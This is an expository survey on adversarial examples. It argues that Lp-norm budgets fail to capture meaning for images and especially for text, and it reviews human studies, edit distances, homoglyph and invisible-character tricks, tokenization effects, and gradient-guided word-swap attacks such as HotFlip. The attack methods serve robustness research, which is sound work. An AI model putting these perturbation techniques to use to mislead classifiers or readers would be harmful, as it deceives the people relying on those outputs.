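A small norm guarantees an unchanged label only when people cannot see the change. Under larger norm bounds, including some in common use, people sometimes give the altered image a different label. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) splits the assumption behind the norm into two claims. The first is that nearness is necessary for similarity, so every image that looks like the original lies within the bound, and the second is that nearness is sufficient, so every image within the bound looks like the original. Both claims fail even for photographs, whose pixel values vary almost continuously, so these failures do not depend on the discreteness of text.

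### Similar images that are far apart

In an image of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, moving the pattern one pixel to the side turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. All four norms then take their largest possible value, but the picture looks the same.

Real photographs are less extreme. Sharif and colleagues measured the changes to two photographs, one of a dog and one of a horse, that other researchers had shifted and rotated slightly. A network then labelled the dog a cat and the horse a truck. Each photograph has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. In each, at least 3,010 of the numbers changed, the largest change was at least 0.87, and the ℓ2 length of the change was at least 15.83. The usual ℓ∞ budget for photographs of this size is 8/255, which allows an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. The altered photographs are adversarial examples in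 the full sense, but they lie far outside this budget, so a model can be robust at every point within it and still fail on them.

Even an obvious change to an image can leave its correct label unchanged. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a test with geometric masks laid over photographs from ten classes. Six people labelled more than 93% of the images correctly at every level of difficulty. One model, fine-tuned on adversarial images, remained fairly accurate, but the others often lost much of their accuracy, starting at the easiest level.

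### Nearby images that people label differently

Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small norm is enough to keep an image's meaning unchanged by asking 399 people online to label 25 images each, choosing from ten categories. One group saw original images, a second saw versions altered to fool a network, and a third saw versions altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. Nobody saw two versions of the same image, so they could not compare them.

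For the digits, a member of the team made the third set by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible while checking the network's answer. For the photographs, an algorithm held the norm fixed while raising the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images look, for the second group and lowering it for the third. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

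| Images and size of change | Original | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 4–5% of pixels on average (ℓ0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ℓ2 length of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ℓ∞ size of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last two columns have almost the same norms, so the norm cannot explain the difference between them. People who saw the hand-edited digits were sure of their answers, with an average confidence of 4.19 out of 5, so they were reading a different digit rather than guessing at a spoiled one. For the photographs in the last column, confidence fell to about 3, which suggests that many had become unclear.

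The photograph results apply to fairly large budgets. The ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255, and the ℓ2 limit of 6 is more than three times 1.74, the largest ℓ2 length that 8/255 allows. Sharif and colleagues chose the ℓ2 limit because they found no established one, and acknowledge that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people.

Choosing another norm does not solve the problem. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports an experiment on just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes people can detect, in which no pixel norm matched people's judgements. The p = 3 norm, which is rarely used, came closest, but the results still varied widely around it. SSIM did not match people's judgements either.

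### Invariance-based adversarial examples

In an invariance-based adversarial example, the correct label changes but the model's answer does not, which is the reverse of the usual case. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea without limiting the size of the change.

One experiment used a classifier that can also run backwards, from its output to an image. The output consists of the logits, which decide the label, and a much larger set of numbers that are not used to decide it. The researchers combined the logits from one image with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but got exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A gradient-based search produced the same failure in ResNet-152, an ordinary network that cannot run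 backwards.

If changes can be any size, however, invariance-based examples are trivial to find. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker could replace a picture of an 8 with a picture of any other digit that the model already mistakes for an 8. They therefore count only changes within a budget ε.

A simple defence for MNIST shows how such examples arise within a budget. Suppose a classifier first turns every pixel below 0.5 into 0 and every other pixel into 1. Most pixels in a digit are close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 rarely has any effect, and the classifier is very robust under ℓ∞. But this step also erases a grey stroke with an intensity of 0.4. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) show a 1 and a 4 that become identical after it.

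Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied a related failure in which the altered image has no clear label. The attack made large changes to CIFAR-10 photographs while keeping a network's answer correct. At an ℓ2 length of about 16, the network still labelled every image correctly with nearly full confidence, while a second network that had no part in the attack labelled only 48.5% correctly. Random noise of the same length reduced the second network's accuracy to about 15%. Two changes of equal length can destroy very different amounts of what makes an image recognisable. The second network is a stand-in for human viewers, and Borji checked the gap directly with only five people.

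### Why one budget cannot prevent both errors

Tramèr and colleagues showed that reducing one kind of error calls for a larger budget, while reducing the other calls for a smaller one. As an example, suppose the possible inputs are points on a line, with the original at 0. The correct label changes at 3 on the right but stays the same as far as −10 on the left, so the label-changing distance is 3.

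Suppose a model is perfectly robust within a budget of 4. It must give the original label everywhere from −4 to 4, so it is wrong from 3 to 4. A budget of 2 does not force that error, but it lets the model change its answer at −5, where the original label is still correct. A budget of 5 prevents that change but makes the model wrong from 3 to 5.

The conflict arises because the point at 3 is closer to the original than the point at −5, but only the point at −5 has the same label as the original. The same problem occurs with photographs. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible.

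A better measure of distance would have to place each input nearer to every input with the same label than to any input with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure, whether or not it is a norm, is as hard as solving the classification task. Given one labelled example of each class, one could use the measure to classify any new input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

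They then tested the trade-off on MNIST. For each digit, an algorithm found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Share of digits that people relabelled |
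|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated (about 26 pixels on average) | 55% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

One model tested in the paper was certified to keep the original label for at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated examples at that limit, it kept the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched those people gave in only 60% of cases according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its detailed results. On the 50 hand-made examples, its labels matched people's in 12% of cases, close to random guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's label stays the same, and the correct label for many of these digits had changed.

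The ordinary test set does not expose the problem because its digits are uniform. MNIST's makers centred and straightened them, and hardly any are ambiguous. A model can therefore rely on a crude feature that stays the same even when the image changes a lot. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, although it would probably be of little use for handwriting in general.

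An ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 is close to half the full range, but choosing a smaller one would only partly help. When Tramèr and colleagues trained models against a range of budgets, even those trained with a budget of 0.2 agreed with people less often on the relabelled digits than an undefended model did. Adding small shifts and rotations to the training images improved agreement, but models trained against large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

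### People tested at the usual budgets

The most common setting for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested people at this budget in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They had trained a network that reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% against AutoAttack, a record at the time, which left 2,629 of the 10,000 test images on which the attack succeeded. GPT-4 and three members of the team labelled these images.

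The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. That is close to the limit of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted for networks by extrapolating from many training runs. The attack does not explain all of people's roughly 10% error rate, since they also mislabelled some of the unaltered versions. When the researchers removed the invalid images, the estimate for people rose to 96.46% and the network's score to 79.49%. These percentages are rough because there were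 only three human labellers, all from the research team, but hundreds of invalid images are too many to be occasional accidents.

How much a change within a given budget affects what people see depends on the network used to compute it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered ImageNet photographs within an ℓ2 budget of 30 and showed each for a fifth of a second. Changes computed with an ordinary network barely affected people's answers, but with a network trained to resist attacks, about 90% of answers left the original category. When the changes were aimed at a chosen category, people reported that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Showing the images for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

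A budget of 30 is large, about two and a half times the ℓ2 length that an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows at this image size. Even so, the contrast between the two networks helps explain why small perturbations seemed for so long to leave an image's meaning unchanged. Attacks on ordinary networks exploit details people ignore. As networks come to rely less on those details, attacks have to change things people can see, so a larger share of the successful attacks produce invalid images.

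Two recent observations fit this explanation, although neither is a controlled test. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience shown images altered by at most 8/255, including a house that a robust model classified as a road. When given a short list of classes, the audience agreed with the model. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) includes a CIFAR-10 image of a ship that an attack on a robust network changed by only 1.12 in ℓ2 norm, and notes that a viewer could mistake it for a car at first glance.

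Robustness within a budget also doesn't make a network categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two networks' labels. Each of the four networks matched people's choices in 49–51% of cases, while the majority choice of other people matched them in 85–87%.

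The first figure is weaker evidence against the networks than it looks, because exactly one of the two agrees with any given answer, so their average has to be 50%. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that weren't used to create the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Because the pictures came from a generator rather than from small changes to photographs, they test where a network's decision boundaries lie, not whether a particular perturbation budget is safe.

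### The case for keeping the norm

Anyone can calculate a norm exactly, without asking people to label each new image. Jacobsen and colleagues, who criticise the norm, grant that it makes robustness measurable and that broader definitions are hard to formalise. In their 2019 paper they call robustness within a norm a useful benchmark task. A shared budget also lets researchers compare models directly. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues could report a gain of about three percentage points over the previous record because both scores used a budget of 8/255 and AutoAttack.

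Invalid images do not undermine such comparisons while scores are well below the human level, but they matter more as scores rise, because a model then gains points for keeping a label that people would no longer give. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing these images from the test set. This would again require human labellers, and a different network may produce different invalid images.

A small enough norm budget is also an adequate guarantee that an image's meaning is unchanged, because people have no reason to relabel an image they cannot tell from the original. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey in which 330 people judged whether photographs of birds had been altered. They did poorly at budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, even though they knew what to look for. They spotted most of the altered images at 4/255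 and more than 80% at 8/255. People who notice a change may still give the bird the same label, so these larger budgets may be safe for most images, but invisibility no longer guarantees it.

Some researchers therefore adjust the budget to the data. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses 3/255 for greyscale tissue images, to avoid changing their true labels, and 8/255 for its other datasets.

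Others use LPIPS, a learned measure of distance that is closer to human vision. It compares a neural network's internal representations of two images rather than their pixels. In the human study in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), LPIPS correlated well with how easily people noticed a change. It also treats small shifts more sensibly than a pixel norm does. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.067 for attacks at 8/255, and 0.074 for harmlessly cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it.

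SSIM is less reliable. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 out of 1 between the horse and its slightly transformed copy, but 0.95 between two portraits with different people's faces. They recommend testing with people alongside any such measure.

The argument for small budgets depends on some changes being too small to see. Text has no such changes, because the smallest edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token, and a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

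## Why does the norm stop working when the input is made of tokens?

A norm measures the difference between two vectors of numbers, so it can't compare two sentences until they are represented as numbers. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, name two obstacles to posing the smallest-change problem for text: there is no clear way to measure the distance between discrete objects such as words or sentences, and a discrete input has no gradient to guide the search. The lack of a distance is the more basic problem because "smallest" has no definite meaning without one, while the lack of a gradient makes the smallest change hard to find. The obvious ways of turning tokens into numbers ignore what the tokens mean. Counting edits gives a well-defined distance, but a single edit can reverse a sentence's meaning.

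### Token numbers and one-hot vectors

Software stores each token as its position in the vocabulary. The order of the vocabulary is arbitrary, so the difference between two positions doesn't measure how similar the tokens are. If "cat" is token 310, "carburettor" is 311 and "kitten" is 9,204, then "cat" is 1 away from "carburettor" and 8,894 away from "kitten". A developer could renumber every token and rearrange the model's table of embeddings to match, and the model would give exactly the same answers even though these differences had changed. Pixel intensities do have a real order, since 100 lies between 99 and 101 in any picture.

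One-hot vectors remove the false order of token IDs, but they also remove every other relation between tokens. The vectors for any two different tokens differ in exactly two entries, each by 1. Their difference therefore always has an ℓ2 norm of √(1² + 1²) = √2 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1, so "cat" is as far from "kitten" as it is from "carburettor".

Joining the vectors of a sentence's tokens end to end gives a single vector for the sentence. The table gives the size of the change from replacing some of the tokens with others.

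| Measure | 1 token replaced | 2 tokens | 8 tokens | k tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 2k |
| ℓ1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 2k |
| ℓ2 | 1.41 | 2 | 4 | √(2k) |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first three measures depend only on the number of replaced tokens, so they rank all changes in the same order. ℓ∞ shows only whether anything changed, so a budget below 1 permits no change and a budget of 1 lets an attacker replace the entire sentence. For images, the choice of norm can change how models rank, but for one-hot vectors these norms measure at most the number of replaced tokens.

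Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, explain that counting changed tokens is not enough, because two changes with the same ℓ0 size can replace a word with a similar one or with its opposite. Renumbering the tokens would not help. A distance that stays the same under every renumbering of the vocabulary must give every pair of different tokens the same value, because renumbering can turn any pair into any other. To put "cat" closer to "kitten" than to "carburettor", a measure needs outside information about the words, such as how people use them.

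One-hot vectors also do not allow a change smaller than one token. A vector with 0.5 in the entry for "cat" and 0.5 in the entry for "dog" lies halfway between the vectors for the two words, but it does not represent any word. The minimal adversarial distance of a sentence is therefore always a whole number of tokens.

### Sentences of different lengths

Subtraction requires two vectors of equal length. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, "the film was good" becomes a vector of 120,000 entries and "the film was not good" one of 150,000, so their difference is undefined. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual remedy, padding, which adds vectors of zeros to the shorter text until it reaches a fixed length. This makes subtraction possible, but the result depends on each word's position. The table compares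 three sentences with "the film was good", padded to five positions.

| Changed sentence | Positions that differ | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| the film was bad | 1 | 1.41 |
| the film was not good | 2 | 1.73 |
| luckily the film was good | 5 | 3 |

Adding "Luckily" doesn't change the opinion of the film, but it moves every other word one place to the right. All five positions therefore differ from the original, much as every pixel did in the shifted image of stripes. The two sentences that reverse the opinion are both closer to the original.

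Some researchers allow only word replacements, which keeps the two texts the same length. *LimeAttack* (2023), a paper on synonym-based attacks, defines the distance between two texts of n words as the share of positions at which the words differ. One replaced word counts as 0.25 in a sentence of four words and as 0.005 in a review of 200. This distance is simple to compute, but it rules out insertions and deletions. Dividing by the length also makes a change to a long text look small, even if the text's meaning depends on the changed word.

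### Levenshtein distance

The standard distance for sequences of unequal length is Levenshtein distance, the least number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i tokens of sequence a and the first j tokens of sequence b. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and otherwise

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + [aᵢ ≠ bⱼ] }

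where the square bracket is 1 if the two tokens differ and 0 if they are the same. The three expressions correspond to deleting a token, inserting one, and replacing or keeping one. A computer works upwards from the shortest beginnings of the two texts and reaches the exact distance after about as many steps as the product of their lengths. Measuring the distance between two given texts is therefore easy, and "luckily the film was good" is now one word from the original instead of five positions.

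The edit distance between two texts depends on the unit being edited. *CERT-ED* (2024), a paper on provable robustness for text classifiers, makes this explicit by defining edit distance relative to a tokenizer, which splits text into units, and a list of permitted operations. The tokenizer defines the units the attacker can edit and may differ from the one the model uses.

| From | To | Unit | Distance | Meaning |
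|---|---|---|---|---|
| the film was good | the film was not good | words | 1 | reversed |
| the film was good | a very enjoyable movie | words | 4 | nearly the same |
| he is not guilty | he is now guilty | characters | 1 | reversed |
| cat | cut | characters | 1 | unrelated |
| cat | kitten | characters | 5 | closely related |

A one-word limit on edits allows the reversal of the film review but excludes the paraphrase. Counting characters instead of words does not help, because inserting "not" and a space takes four edits, while replacing "film" with "movie" takes five. Levenshtein distance measures similarity of spelling and word order, which are only loosely related to meaning.

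### Why no edit budget is safe for every sentence

A budget is safe for a sentence only if it is smaller than the sentence's label-changing distance, the size of the smallest change that alters the correct answer. If the task is to report the verdict, that distance is one character for "he is not guilty", because changing "not" to "now" reverses the verdict. No edit is smaller than one character, so no budget that allows an edit is safe for every sentence.

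With images, a researcher who finds that a budget alters some correct labels can choose a smaller one, but with text the budget cannot go below one edit without ruling out any change. People usually find an image hard to label if it lies very close to the border between two true classes, whereas a perfectly clear sentence can be one character away from its opposite, as when "He is not guilty" becomes "He is now guilty." Zhang and colleagues similarly contrast deleting a negation, which changes the sentiment of a sentence, with altering individual pixels, which does not turn a cat into another animal.

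Newspapers guarded against this kind of edit long before anyone studied it in language models. According to The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington State, the Associated Press once had a rule that reporters should write "innocent" instead of "not guilty", in case "not" dropped out. Columbia Journalism Review's *Lost innocence* mentions a second danger, that "not" might accidentally become "now".

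An unsafe budget also distorts robust accuracy. Suppose a test consists of the two sentences "he is not guilty" and "he is now guilty", with a budget of one character. Changing one character turns either sentence into the other. A classifier that labels both correctly gives a different answer after the change, so its robust accuracy is 0%. A classifier that always answers "not guilty" stays correct on the first sentence, so its robust accuracy is 50%.

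Small edits are not usually harmful. Using 26 letters and the space, there are 875 strings exactly one edit away from "he is not guilty": 416 by replacement, 443 by insertion and 16 by deletion. Most are misspellings, such as "he is not guilry", and a reader would still report the same verdict. Wang and colleagues note that people cope well with misspellings. A model's average performance over random typos can therefore be a sensible test. But a definition that covers every edit within the budget is a problem because it includes the few that change the answer.

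The label-changing distance also varies with the text. A long review that praises a film in ten places will probably still be positive after losing any one word, so a budget of one word may be safe for it. But someone has to understand a text to know whether the budget is safe, and norms were attractive because a computer could calculate them without understanding the input.

### Small edits that change the correct answer

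Edits of this kind are easy to make for many tasks. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits by hand to test items from ten datasets, typically changing the correct answer. In a sentence about an astronaut's career, replacing "once she was picked" with "before she was picked" reverses the order of two events. In a debate about whether schools should have uniforms, replacing "worn" with "banned" turns an argument against uniforms into an argument for them. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the original tests.

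One film review in the collection was edited in several places to change its verdict from negative to positive. The size of a hand-made edit like this is an upper bound on the label-changing distance, since a smaller edit might also have worked. The distance also depends on the task. The edit to the astronaut sentence changes the answer to "which event came first?" but not the answer to "who became an astronaut?"

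Gardner and colleagues define the neighbourhood of a test item as everything within a distance ε of it, as one would for images. But they don't specify a distance function for text and instead rely on experts to judge what counts as a small change. This is reasonable for building a test, but it means nobody can compute the neighbourhood.

If a model misses such a change, the result is an invariance-based adversarial example. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls these examples obstinate and ordinary adversarial examples fickle. In one example, a model decides whether two questions are duplicates, and the original question asks for the difference between an analog and a digital system. The model wrongly changed its answer to "not duplicates" when "digitized" replaced "digital", and wrongly kept its answer, with 97.6% confidence, when "sameness" replaced "difference".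 Both edits replace one word, so counting edits cannot distinguish them.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether training a model to withstand harmless edits makes it ignore important ones. They used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The synonym attack could replace any number of words with near-synonyms and succeeded if the model's answer changed. The antonym attack could replace only one word with its opposite and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. The table compares three ways of training two language models, BERT and RoBERTa.

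| Model and training | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, random synonyms | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, synonyms and antonyms | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, random synonyms | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, synonyms and antonyms | 27.5% | 33.0% |

Training on random synonyms cut the first kind of error by more than two thirds but made the second kind more common. Tramèr and colleagues found the same trade-off for images, with the same cause. Training on synonyms and antonyms together reduced both kinds of error compared with ordinary training, but it protected less well against synonyms than training on synonyms alone.

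The antonym figures are probably somewhat too high, because an antonym does not always change the correct answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun". Changing "great" to "bad" makes the sentence odd, but it still implies that the speaker wants to go outdoors. Chen and colleagues left out pairs of unrelated sentences, where an antonym would often make no difference.

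### A test on financial news

Cioboata and Bildea (2026) ran another experiment of this kind in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*. They tested whether FinBERT, a model that labels financial text as positive, negative or neutral, detects when a small edit reverses the financial meaning of a sentence. They collected 657 sentences from three sets of financial news and tweets, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model, to select the 317 that named a specific company or institution and gave a figure for its performance.

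The same language model replaced key terms with their opposites from a fixed list, such as "profit" with "loss", "revenue" with "cost" and "earnings" with "losses". Its instructions were to leave all names, dates and numbers unchanged and keep the sentence grammatical. Cioboata and Bildea counted the attack as successful if FinBERT gave the original and edited sentences the same label, as it did for 288 of the 317 sentences (90.85%).

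| FinBERT's label for the original | Sentences | Label unchanged after the edit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 213 | 191 | 89.7% |
| Negative | 100 | 94 | 94.0% |
| Neutral | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |

In one case, the attack changed a report that an oil company's operating profit had risen to €145 million to say that its operating cost had risen to that amount, and FinBERT labelled both versions positive. It also labelled both a fall in a postal company's earnings and a fall in its losses as negative. Its label did change when a clothing company's growing operating profit became a growing operating loss. Cioboata and Bildea write that the attack worked best on positive sentences, but the success rate they report is higher for negative ones.

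Each published example differs from its original by one word, which is about as small as an edit to text can be. In 305 of the 317 pairs (96.21%), both versions had the same number of FinBERT tokens. The label stayed the same in 90.8% of these pairs and in 91.7% of the other 12. Because the second group is so small, this is weak evidence that a change in token count makes no difference.

The 90.85% is a rate of unchanged labels, and FinBERT's error rate on the edited sentences may be lower. Cioboata and Bildea do not report asking people to label those sentences. They assume that swapping the key term reverses the correct label, which is convincing for "profit" and "loss" but less so for "revenue" and "cost", since a growing company's costs often rise too. It is unclear what a reversed label would be for the four neutral sentences. The criterion also doesn't account for whether FinBERT labeled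 the original sentence correctly. If FinBERT had wrongly labeled a positive sentence negative and the swap did reverse the correct label, the unchanged label would now be correct.

Cioboata and Bildea attribute the failures to FinBERT's reliance on words such as "rose" and "dropped" and on the figures beside them. Their examples fit this explanation, but they have not yet measured the model's attention to these words in detail and leave that for future work. FinBERT dates from 2019 and has 110 million parameters, so the result is a poor guide to how a current large language model would perform. The result does show that a model can be very stable under one-word changes because it is insensitive to the word that matters.

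### Different strings that look the same

Edit counts can also be wrong in the opposite direction, when a large change to the stored text is invisible to a reader. Computers store text as a string of code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) gives the example of the Latin letter x and the Cyrillic letter х, which look the same but have different code points. *Data interference* (2025) calls such look-alikes homoglyphs. Replacing one with the other counts as a character edit, although a reader sees no change.

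Some characters have no width and are invisible. *Fall of Giants* (2021) points out that a sentence can contain any number of them, so two texts that look identical can be a thousand edits apart. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that text messages containing look-alike or invisible characters rendered identically on Android and iOS phones. These changes are the closest equivalent in text to an imperceptible change to an image, because readers have no reason to change the label. A small edit budget would exclude most of them but still allow "not" to become "now", which can reverse a sentence's meaning.

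Models do not process text as human readers do, so the hidden difference can affect their answers. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) found that look-alike characters substantially reduced the performance of the language models of the time but affected human readers only mildly or not at all. Current models do better. According to *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), the most popular ones recognise many look-alikes and read them as the original characters, but still miss some.

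One remedy is to convert both texts to a standard form before measuring the distance. *Data interference* describes how Unicode does this for characters it treats as equivalent. For example, a computer can store "é" as one character or as "e" followed by a separate accent. The two versions are two edits apart, and standardising them reduces the distance to zero. But Unicode does not treat the Latin and Cyrillic letters as equivalent, so they stay different. Deleting every invisible character would cause problems for Persian, which regularly uses one of them, the zero-width non-joiner, in prefixes, suffixes and compound words. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) sets out additional methods for detecting suspicious characters.

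### One string, many token sequences

A model can receive the same string as different sequences of tokens. A tokenizer can in principle split "cat" into "cat", "c" + "at", "ca" + "t" or "c" + "a" + "t", if all these pieces are in its vocabulary. A string of n characters has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ such splits, so the 16 characters of "he is not guilty" have up to 32,768. The distance between any two splits of the same string is zero when measured in characters, but turning "cat" into "c" + "a" + "t" takes three token edits.

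A tokenizer normally splits the same text the same way, and the model learns almost entirely from these standard splits. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on 20 benchmarks with the same text split in other ways. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) did the same with six tasks in 27 languages. The table gives the average drop in performance relative to the standard split.

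| Model | Test | Random split | One token per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Zheng and colleagues | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zheng and colleagues | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Zheng and colleagues | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B was the only model in both tests, and its loss was about twice as large across the 27 languages as on the benchmarks of Zheng and colleagues, who worked mainly in English. The tasks also differed, so language may not explain the whole gap. But Ghosh and Jyothi found that languages whose words the tokenizer normally breaks into more pieces were more sensitive to a change in how the words were split.

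Splitting the same text into different tokens can also improve a model's accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 36.5% of a set of sums with ten-digit numbers when its tokenizer grouped the digits from the left, as it normally does. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them in threes from the right, as in 1,234,567,890, it answered 70.2% correctly.

These experiments used random or fixed splits, so they measure typical losses, not the loss from the worst split an attacker could find. Someone who can only send text to a model cannot choose the split, but developers can change it. Ghosh and Jyothi note that removing tokens from a vocabulary after training, or replacing the tokenizer to suit a new language, can make a model receive familiar text in unfamiliar pieces, and its answer can then change even though the text is identical.

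## How are small changes to a text searched for?

Once researchers have chosen a distance, such as the number of replaced words, they search through combinations of edits for the smallest change that alters a model's output. There are so many combinations that a complete search is practical only for very small changes or very short lists of replacements. Researchers therefore use faster, incomplete searches, which often find a larger change than necessary.

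### The size of the search

Suppose a sentence has 20 words and the vocabulary has 50,000. There are 20 × 49,999, or about a million, ways to replace one word. There are 190 ways to choose two positions and 49,999² ways to fill each pair, or about 4.75 × 10¹¹ ways to replace two words. A computer that tests 1,000 sentences a second would need about 17 minutes to try every one-word replacement and about 15 years to try every two-word replacement.

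Most of these replacements produce nonsense, so most methods allow only a short list of similar words. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of altered texts as (T + 1)^W − 1, where W is the number of words and T is the number of replacements for each. Each word can stay the same or be replaced in T ways, and the 1 is subtracted to exclude the original text. With ten synonyms for each of 20 words, there are 11²⁰ combinations, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰, and the same computer would need 21 billion years to check them.

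| Words replaced | Any word in the vocabulary | Ten synonyms per word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,980 | 200 |
| 2 | 4.75 × 10¹¹ | 19,000 |
| 3 | 1.42 × 10¹⁷ | 1,140,000 |
| 4 | 3.03 × 10²² | 48,450,000 |

Testing every combination in one row before moving to the next gives the exact minimum, because the first row with a success gives the smallest number of replacements that works. With ten synonyms per word, this is practical for up to three or four replacements. Lei, Wu and colleagues proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2019) that the general problem is NP-hard. An algorithm that always found the best replacements quickly could also solve subset-sum, the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

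### Following the gradient to a word

In an early attempt, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues extended the minimal-norm problem from images to sequences (*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2016). They suggested using the number of changed steps as the norm, which for a text is the number of replaced words. Their network classified film reviews as positive or negative and represented each word by an embedding of 128 numbers.

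For a chosen word, their algorithm computes how the network's output depends on each of the 128 numbers that represent it. It keeps only the signs, which show whether raising or lowering each number would make the current label less likely. It then searches a dictionary of 10,000 words for the one whose difference from the original word best matches those signs. It repeats this for other words until the label changes.

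Papernot and colleagues' algorithm succeeded on all 2,000 reviews in the training set, replacing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. For example, the network labelled "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" positive after "Excellent" replaced "I". The altered review still advises against the film but is no longer grammatical. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, objected that Papernot and colleagues had minimised the number of replacements without considering meaning or grammar. The algorithm may not find the smallest number of replacements either, because it stops at its first success and never checks whether fewer would have been enough.

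Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the size of the gradient as well as its signs. Their method estimates how much a replacement will raise the model's loss:

estimated change in loss = (e_new − e_old) · g

Here e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new tokens, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Ebrahimi and colleagues write the formula with one-hot vectors, which produces the same number. One run of the model and one gradient calculation give g for every position. An attacker can then score all million single replacements in the 20-word sentence without running the model again.

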